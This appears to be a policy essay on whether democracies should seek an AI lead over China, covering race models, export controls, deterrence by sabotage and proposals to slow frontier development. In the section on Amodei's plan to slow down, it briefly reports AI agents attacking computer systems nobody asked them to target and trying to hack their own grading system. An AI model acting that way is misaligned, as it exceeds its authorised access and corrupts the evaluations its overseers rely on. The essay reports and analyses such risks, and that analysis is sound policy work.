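The conclusion that democracies should lead in AI also assumes that pursuing a lead does not make AI itself more dangerous. *The Hopium Wars*, a critique of the argument, calls the contest a "suicide race". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had done more than anyone to popularise the argument, proposed slowing down. Each of the argument's three premises is also open to dispute.

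### Four versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most dramatic version of this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is about superintelligence, by which he means AI much smarter than the best human scientists. He thinks billions of automated researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. In his view, a country with a lead of one to three years could then defeat its rivals as easily as an American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, and might even find and destroy their nuclear weapons before launch.

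Aschenbrenner praised the chip controls but did not rely on them. He thought China's seven-nanometre chips were good enough, China could build power stations faster than the United States, and its spies could easily steal American methods or finished models. He therefore wanted much stricter security at American laboratories. In a summary of the essays, Aschenbrenner (2024) also predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. In return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence, China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in its affairs.

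Amodei proposed his "entente" of democracies that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and a share in the benefits of AI as the carrot, offered to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, he argued, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

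He saw no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. But democracies with superior AI could offer people under dictatorships information and AI services that their governments could not block.

DeepSeek's success prompted a narrower version of the argument in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei expected AI that beats almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead in this "bipolar" world by devoting more talent and money to military uses. If it could not, the world would be "unipolar", with only the United States and its allies having such AI, at least for a while. He wanted authoritarian countries to share in the scientific and medical benefits but not to gain military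 dominance.

In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, and when an American company makes a breakthrough, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, China puts them to use faster, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic describes a lasting contest over the best models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad, and "resilience", meaning each country's ability to stay politically stable while AI transforms its economy. It cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line.

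| Version | Main means | Size of the lead | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | secure laboratories, a government project | about 2 years | a deal that leaves China's government alone |
| Amodei, October 2024 | allied supply chains, fast scaling, chip controls | "clear", even if temporary | promoting democracy |
| Amodei, January 2025 | chip controls | no figure | preventing Chinese military dominance |
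| Anthropic, May 2026 | stricter controls, action against distillation, exports | 12 to 24 months | setting the rules and norms for AI |

The goal of avoiding a war conflicts with the goal of protecting Chinese citizens from their government. If the democratic coalition promised not to interfere in China's affairs, that would help to avoid a war, but the coalition could not then use its lead in AI to protect those citizens.

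### American dominance and a shared lead

Trump's AI Action Plan calls for American dominance and does not require partners to be democracies. His administration has negotiated large chip deals with Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are all monarchies. It also formed a coalition called Pax Silica, which began with Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom. Most of these countries are democracies, but the coalition's purpose is to secure supply chains. It covers everything from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI*.

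For democracies to lead in AI together, the United States would have to share both computing power and decisions. The Carnegie Endowment argues for sharing computing power on the practical grounds that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. It calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. An ally that can supply land and power sooner therefore has something valuable to offer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. The partnership would start with a pilot project, increase investment gradually and later absorb other projects.

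The democracies would be very unequal partners. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and says no coalition of middle powers can come close. Allies have more influence over chipmaking, where they control essential machines and memory. But the United States controls access to its companies' models, and when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best ones in June 2026, it at first made no exception for allies.

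### Will a lead soon bring a large advantage?

Aschenbrenner's own numbers allow a rough check of his Gulf War comparison. The coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and killed 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, a one-year lead would equal about ten years at the old pace, which is less than the coalition had. Matching the coalition would take a lead of two to three years. A Chinese lag of four to eight months would equal three to seven years at the old pace.

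The comparison also assumes that an army can field new weapons as quickly as AI can invent them. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, disputes this. He studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, and found that they take decades to spread. Electricity transformed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Anthropic believes a government could field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years". Ding traces this claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the development cycle for weapons has shrunk to weeks, and replies that people have exaggerated what AI contributes to drones.

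Ding also mocks the forecasts because transformative AI always seems to be two years away. Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now says 2028. Kannegieter (2024) had similar doubts about Aschenbrenner's date of 2027. Ding's criticism is a little unfair, because Anthropic gave a range after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, saying possibly 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030.

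By late 2026 there was also good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. In November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal company data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it faulted one of the company's risk reports for weak analysis and for overlooking the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research.

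METR and Ding can both be right, because METR measured how fast models improve inside one company, while Ding studied how fast other organisations learn to use a technology. Ding's example is an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents. A ministry or an army would find such changes much harder.

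In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepts that slow adoption is real but thinks it will only provide extra time, because start-ups can help slow companies adopt AI or replace them. Sales figures give this view some support. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. That is much faster than the history of electricity would suggest, though buying AI is easier than reorganising around it.

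Hacking requires less reorganisation than most uses of AI, because an intelligence agency can use a newly found software flaw almost at once. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser, using its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for the same bugs. Ding isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and notes that the project also found that many of the browser's defences were fairly strong. Still, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in hacking and in AI research long before it changed the balance between armies.

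Slow adoption might even favour the United States. Amodei thinks China would make better military use of equally good AI, but Ding points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also finds that China is well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industries.

Whether the chip controls do more good than harm also depends on timing. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because he expects the critical period to end by 2030 at the latest. If AI takes more than a decade to affect national power, as Ding expects, the chip industry that the controls encourage China to build will be ready in time to matter.

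### Would democracies use the advantage better?

Past dictators needed soldiers, police officers and informers, some of whom refused orders or changed sides. AI could do much of their work. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police and soldiers that always obey, which would end the risk of a coup or a popular uprising. Amodei describes AI that could pick out disloyal citizens from billions of conversations, tailor propaganda to each person over years, and give superhuman strategic advice. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where facial recognition and biometric data collection already allow repression on a scale that human officers could not manage alone.

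In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner prefers democracies because, he says, nobody knows the right values, so a society needs ways to notice its mistakes and change course. A dictator with superintelligence could make his mistakes permanent. The argument is unusual in not claiming that democracies have better values.

But AI could replace reluctant soldiers and officials in a democracy too. Amodei accepts this, and ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the governments and companies that might misuse it to seize power. For example, he thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record everything people say in public places. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Democracies still have courts, elections and a free press,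 which most dictatorships lack, so it is reasonable to claim that democracies would use AI better as long as those institutions work. Amodei says some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

Amodei also puts AI companies on his list, which he admits is awkward as the head of one. They own large data centres, understand the models best and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. They lack a state's legitimacy, and much of what they would need to do to seize power is illegal, but ordinary corporate governance exists mainly to protect shareholders. He wants outsiders to watch the companies and their links to government closely, and suggests that companies publicly promise not to privately stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

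Supporters of the argument also worry about China's exports. Anthropic says Chinese surveillance technology has helped autocrats elsewhere suppress dissent. Ding replies by quoting Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who study internet governance. They see the fear that China will spread authoritarian values through internet infrastructure as a mirror image of the old American belief that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller expect Chinese technology to do little to increase repression in countries that have not already embraced authoritarianism.

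These claims are compatible, because better surveillance tools can strengthen an existing dictatorship without turning a democracy into one. Buyers can also change a language model more easily than a telephone network. For example, the American company Perplexity offered its users a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove the censorship. American exports carry a risk too. Amodei worries that undemocratic governments could seize the data centres that foreign companies build in their countries.

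Even a large American lead would offer limited protection to people in China. If Chinese companies are 12 to 24 months behind, their government still gets each new tool of repression, just that much later. Amodei acknowledges that several equally strong powers could each repress their own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He hopes that a coalition with much better AI could contain authoritarian governments and limit what they do at home, but the coalition would have to use its lead against them.

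### Can democracies keep a lead?

The unipolar world that Amodei thought possible in January 2025 has not arrived, nor has a fully bipolar one. China has millions of AI chips, counting Huawei's output and smuggled American chips, but many are weak. The United States has several times as much compute and is some months ahead.

Whether such a lead lasts depends on how fast the follower advances relative to the leader. Suppose the leader starts 12 months ahead. If both advance at the same pace, the lead stays at 12 months. If the follower advances at three-quarters of the leader's pace, the lead grows to 18 months after two years. If copying lets the follower advance a quarter faster than the leader, the lead shrinks to six months over the same period.

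Anthropic expects the follower to be slower, because the leader can use its extra compute to speed up AI research. Amodei calls the possible result a runaway advantage. No such advantage was evident by the summer of 2026, since Chinese models had stayed less than a year behind despite a large compute gap. But most of that evidence predates the faster research that METR measured in October.

Faster research could make American models much better than China's without lengthening the American lead in months. Suppose AI makes American research ten times faster and has the same effect in China a year later. China would still be a year behind, but in that year the United States would make as much progress as it used to make in ten. This advantage might be temporary, and its lasting effects would depend on how the United States used it.

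Aschenbrenner wants to use that time to strike a deal, and cites nuclear weapons as proof that this works. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they agreed not to build bombs. But the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, until the first Soviet test in 1949. The Soviet Union was a partner in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and remained a nuclear power. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for an agreement between rivals than for one imposed by a clear winner.

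A year is also a short time for a government to do anything difficult. The Commerce Department took 17 months after inspecting Megaspeed to restrict sales to that one company. Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead, and Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months. Either would leave little time to negotiate a new international order, especially since Amodei would like to spend some of those months on safety.

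Trying to gain a lead may also make China move faster. Aschenbrenner advised Americans to assume that China would eventually make an all-out attempt at AGI. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world he describes. By spring 2026 there had been little sign of an all-out Chinese attempt. If China made one in response to American policy, both Aschenbrenner's warning and the objection would be right.

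### When the leading democracy's own checks weaken

A democracy could lead an authoritarian rival by 12 months and elect a president who wants to escape the limits on the office, when AI already does much of the work in its intelligence agencies, drone forces and ministries. Fisher's *Liberty by Design* advises planning for this possibility and designing a government to survive a would-be tyrant.

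Normally, such a president would need thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some would refuse, resign or talk to reporters. If AI agents do the same work, a few loyal people may be enough to direct them. Amodei describes this danger as having too few "fingers on the button". The courts and the legislature would still exist, but they work slowly. The United States elects a new Congress every two years, so a president who acted soon after an election could use the whole 12-month lead before the next one.

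The lead itself adds to the danger. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend against AI-controlled drones, hacking and propaganda. If that also holds within a country, opposition parties, newspapers and courts would need models about as good as the president's. They could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's American customers did after the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026. In this scenario, the only other government with models nearly as good would be the authoritarian rival.

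One possible reply is that a Chinese lead would be even worse. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* would prefer an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one if forced to choose, but points out that there are other options. Ding makes the same criticism of Anthropic's two scenarios. One alternative is that the two countries stay closely matched and neither can dominate the other.

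Whether a democracy's lead is better than a close match depends on how reliable the checks on its government are. In a made-up example, the harm is 100 if an unchecked ruler has a commanding lead, 20 if the rivals are closely matched, and zero if a healthy democracy leads. If the leading democracy's checks fail with probability p, the expected harm of its lead is 100 × p, so the lead is better than a close match only if p is below 20%. A close match could be much more dangerous than 20 suggests. But the more power AI gives the leader, the more harm an unchecked ruler could do, and the more reliable the democracy's checks have to be. A huge advantage from AI would therefore make it more urgent to stay ahead of China and also riskier to trust any one government with the lead.

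Most versions of the argument are weak in this case. The goal of American dominance sets no condition on how the United States is governed. Aschenbrenner values democracy for its ability to correct mistakes, but he expects a government project, which is what a would-be tyrant would want to inherit. Anthropic's May paper says elected governments should be responsible for AI, but the president in this example was elected. The paper mentions political resilience as part of the competition, then sets the subject aside.

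The entente offers some protection, because allies could stop supplying lithography machines or memory. But existing data centres would keep running, so this pressure would probably take more than a year to work. Allies would also have to break with the country that defends them.

The most defensible version of the argument is that democracies should seek a lead over authoritarian states only while each of them effectively limits its own government's use of AI. Amodei takes a similar position in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way that does not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He completely rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons with great caution, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee them. Fisher similarly warns that automating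 the military and the executive without strengthening the checks on them could permanently end political freedom.

The example suggests two further conditions. Courts, legislatures and independent organisations need guaranteed access to models about as good as the executive's. Allies need access that one government cannot cancel with a letter, so that at least some other democracies can resist if the leading one fails.

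These limits must be in place before the government hands its work to AI, since a president who already controls such a system could block them. The conditional argument therefore supports keeping chips from China more strongly than it supports quickly automating the American army and civil service. Chip controls do not directly give a president new powers at home, and they may allow more time to write the limits. But they also lengthen the lead that a future tyrant would inherit. In the United States, Congress would have to pass most of these limits, and it would need either the signature of the president they restrain or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

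## Whether seeking a lead makes AI more dangerous

A developer with a year's lead over its rivals, unlike one with a two-week lead, can spend months testing a model and correcting its faults and still finish first. Supporters of an American lead therefore argue that it would make AI safer as well as keep the technology out of authoritarian hands. Critics reply that trying to get ahead makes the other side hurry, so neither ever feels secure enough to slow down.

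### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

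Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. The follower can overtake only by setting its own safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Its chance of success would then be at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as:

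s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower, so it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, or complete safety (s = 1) if Δ ÷ e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.3. That would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, more than the 0.25 it could expect if the leader won, so it would lower its safety level.

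The table gives the risk of disaster for other values. A lead of 1 equals the head start a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Lead | Hostility 0.25 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### When a wide lead helps

In the model, a wider lead lowers the risk at every level of hostility, which supports the case for staying ahead. But halving the hostility has the same effect as doubling the lead. If a policy doubles both, the risk does not change. For example, a lead of 0.2 with a hostility of 0.5 is as dangerous as a lead of 0.4 with a hostility of 1. Chip controls probably increase both the American lead and Chinese hostility. Nobody can measure either on this scale, so the model does not show whether the controls make a disaster less likely.

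The leading team's room for caution depends on its lead over the second-best team, wherever that team is. A long lead over China gives an American company no extra room if its closest rival is also American. Extra competitors generally increase the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, hostility is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the average risk is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

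For a lead to improve safety, the leader also has to know that it is ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses its precautions on that basis alone, so the size of its lead makes no difference. In a two-team race with a hostility of 0.5, a leader with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.53 whether its rival's capability is 0.7 or 0.1.

More information can nevertheless increase the danger, because teams that know they are neck and neck cut the most corners. In the two-team case with capabilities between 0 and 2 and a hostility of 1, the average risk is:

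- zero if no team knows even its own capability
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if both teams know both

Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. When hostility between teams is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

Some of the model's simplifications make a lead look safer than it would be in practice. The race ends when one team wins, so the follower's AI never matters. A real follower would finish its own AI some months later, perhaps after cutting corners to catch up. The leader in the model also uses its whole spare lead to improve safety, but nothing obliges a real government or company to do so. Trump's AI Action Plan cites the goal of winning as a reason to remove regulations. And because chance alone determines capability in the model, it leaves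 out what critics of the chip controls fear most, which is that one side will provoke the other into investing more.

### How one side's defence alarms the other

Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. A state takes a step to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure even if neither wanted a conflict. Washington presents its chip controls as a way to keep AI from the Chinese military. To Beijing, rules that cover every Chinese company and tighten every year or two can look like an attempt to stop the country from developing. China's rare earth controls then look to Washington like proof that it should not depend on China for anything.

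There is strong evidence that China retaliates, since Beijing has repeatedly answered American controls with its own. There is weaker evidence that Chinese developers skip safety work to catch up, which would be more dangerous. By the spring of 2026, China's government had shown little sign of racing to AGI, and a shortage of chips limits how fast Chinese companies can move.

Competition can also weaken regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it did not become law. Supporters of the moratorium warned that America would otherwise lose to China. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill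 the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. If each government cites the other as a reason to deregulate, both may end up with weaker rules than either would have chosen alone.

Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation to gain a lead makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation seriously slows companies down, and being faster makes a country safer overall.

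Abiri doubts that a lead would last, citing test results in which the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. American models have stayed some months ahead since then, but that is a small gain for permanently giving up safety rules.

He points out that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and cites research that found environmental laws generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is a reasonable argument for testing and disclosure rules, but it does not apply to rules meant to slow developers down.

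His third and strongest objection is that deregulation removes the checks that make it harder for criminals and terrorists to misuse AI, and that a country's own models can cause harm at home whichever country is ahead.

The pattern fits the United States better than China. American companies and officials have often cited competition with China to argue against regulation, while the Chinese government made Baidu wait months for a licence to release its chatbot in 2023. China may have loosened other rules to help its companies compete, but its government has not treated controlling AI as incompatible with leading in it.

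### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that a lead wide enough to put the United States on the verge of building superintelligence would give China a reason to stop the project by force. China would be at the mercy of the United States if the project succeeded, and in danger along with everyone else if the United States lost control of the system.

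Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state deters the other from seeking dominance by threatening to disable its AI projects. The attacker might begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centres. They think this balance already exists to some extent, and they want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which responses to expect, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. They also want tight control over AI chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

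In the race model, a lead of 1 removes all danger, but under this form of deterrence, a lead that large could trigger an attack.

The main criticism is that nobody knows when to carry out the threat. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a training run meant to produce a dangerous superintelligence may look much like one for a commercial model. A government could wait too long for proof, or act on suspicion and start a war over a commercial model. Sabotage might also gain little time, since a developer can keep copies of its weights and methods elsewhere. A nuclear power may also escalate if its data centres are bombed.

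### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei had long argued for keeping ahead of China. As recently as May 2026, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* described democracies' task as mainly to avoid squandering their advantage. That September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress at the frontier and gave two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

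He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two would be useful. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check how it trains models and whether it keeps its promises.
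2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added an outline for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. The law would also impose a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve later ones. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

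Anthropic adopted a shorter, 14-day waiting period as an experiment. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated how much these steps would achieve. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer slowdown. The figures are medians from a model with very wide ranges:

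| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the effect would be slightly larger.

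### Why slowing down would need tighter controls

If the United States slows down alone, the delay shrinks its lead. The best Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to eight months. A six-month lead could absorb the two-month delay from a legal waiting period, but a five-month delay would use up nearly all of it. The lead might shrink by less than the delay, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy.

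A lead of that size is shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, so he combines slowing down with "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports three bills: the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines; the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over sales of AI chips to China; and the Chip Security Act, which is meant to make exported chips easier to track. Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

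This works better for a short delay than for a long one. If AI progress continues at its recent pace, then by a rough calculation even strict controls that left the United States with 17 times China's compute would produce a lead of only 10 to 15 months, so controls alone are unlikely to produce a two-year lead.

Lifland, by contrast, thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, so no realistic American lead is long enough, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China.

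In the race model, Amodei's tighter controls are meant to preserve the US lead at the risk of greater hostility, since they could convince Beijing that the United States wants to slow down only after making sure that China cannot catch up. Lifland's pause is meant to reduce hostility, but the United States could lose part of its lead before China had promised anything.

### Who should set the pace?

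Many people who accept that AI is moving too fast would not want Anthropic to decide how fast it should go. The company chose a 14-day waiting period for itself but recommended that the law require at least 60 days. Its share price rose about 8% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the measures to cost it much. A limit that slowed every company equally would also tend to preserve the current ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top.

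Amodei replies that he wants a law, and that one company's promises only show what is possible. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a responsible company attracts talented people and its rivals copy its practices. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify speeding up the field.

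Competitors who agree to slow down may also break competition law, so Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support. He wants the government to follow a clear process when deciding whether to block a model, so that its judgements are not arbitrary or secret. The need for such a process was evident in June 2026, when an unexplained letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models. Lifland thinks some decisions will be disputed because nobody knows enough about measuring risk, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

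Governments disagree about which of them should take part. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to one of Amodei's earlier proposals, argues that a global danger calls for rules that extend beyond one group of allies. It proposes a UN General Assembly process to work out how to verify limits on frontier AI, with a central role in setting standards for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. It also proposes that a body with wider legitimacy certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

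Amodei's September plan partly addresses this by including authoritarian governments in its third step, though most countries would still have little influence over the plan. But a UN process would be slow, and only the two countries that train nearly all frontier models could carry out its decisions. An agreement between the US and China that other governments could join later would probably be quicker.

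### Beijing's position

China's government says it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. In September 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether talks with the United States would be a sufficient framework for the world. Guo endorsed the talks but returned to the UN's role and to a "fair and equitable" system, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position appeals to countries that American-led groups leave out. It also suits China, which has more allies in the General Assembly than in any group of rich democracies.

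In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

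The essay weakens the argument that Chinese leaders cannot take the danger seriously. But it contains no promise to act, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down.

### What the two governments have agreed

In written commitments from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts of these commitments, which are almost identical. The White House reported that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

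The channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, officials could use the channel to explain that the government had not ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what each side must tell the other.

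The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced less in writing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

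A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounded like a more definite agreement, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this. In 2024, by contrast, the White House had put in writing that Joe Biden and Xi both wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

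| Subject | Where the commitment appears |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | written statements by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | written statements by both governments |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's written account, as an appeal by Xi |
| "Minimum guardrails" | news reports of the summit |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent's interview |

None of these commitments limits what either country may build. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders also promised an action plan for "strategic stability" and were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

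### What verification would need

A channel for reporting incidents can work without inspections, because each government decides what to report. But a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is very hard to check. Satellite images cannot show whether a person approved a strike, and an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour may be involved in name only.

A limit on AI development would be easier to check if it applied to something physical. Inspectors could start with a list of the data centres large enough for frontier training. They would then have to use power records, meters or visits to confirm how many chips each one holds and what the chips are being used for. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Lifland cites as one possible deal, would track AI chips and monitor their use.

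A waiting period like Amodei's is harder to verify because it limits what a company does with a model it has already trained, and a model's help with research can look much like ordinary programming. Checking would require access to the company's internal records. Amodei's embedded evaluators could inspect those records in the United States, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories soon. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could at least partly measure.

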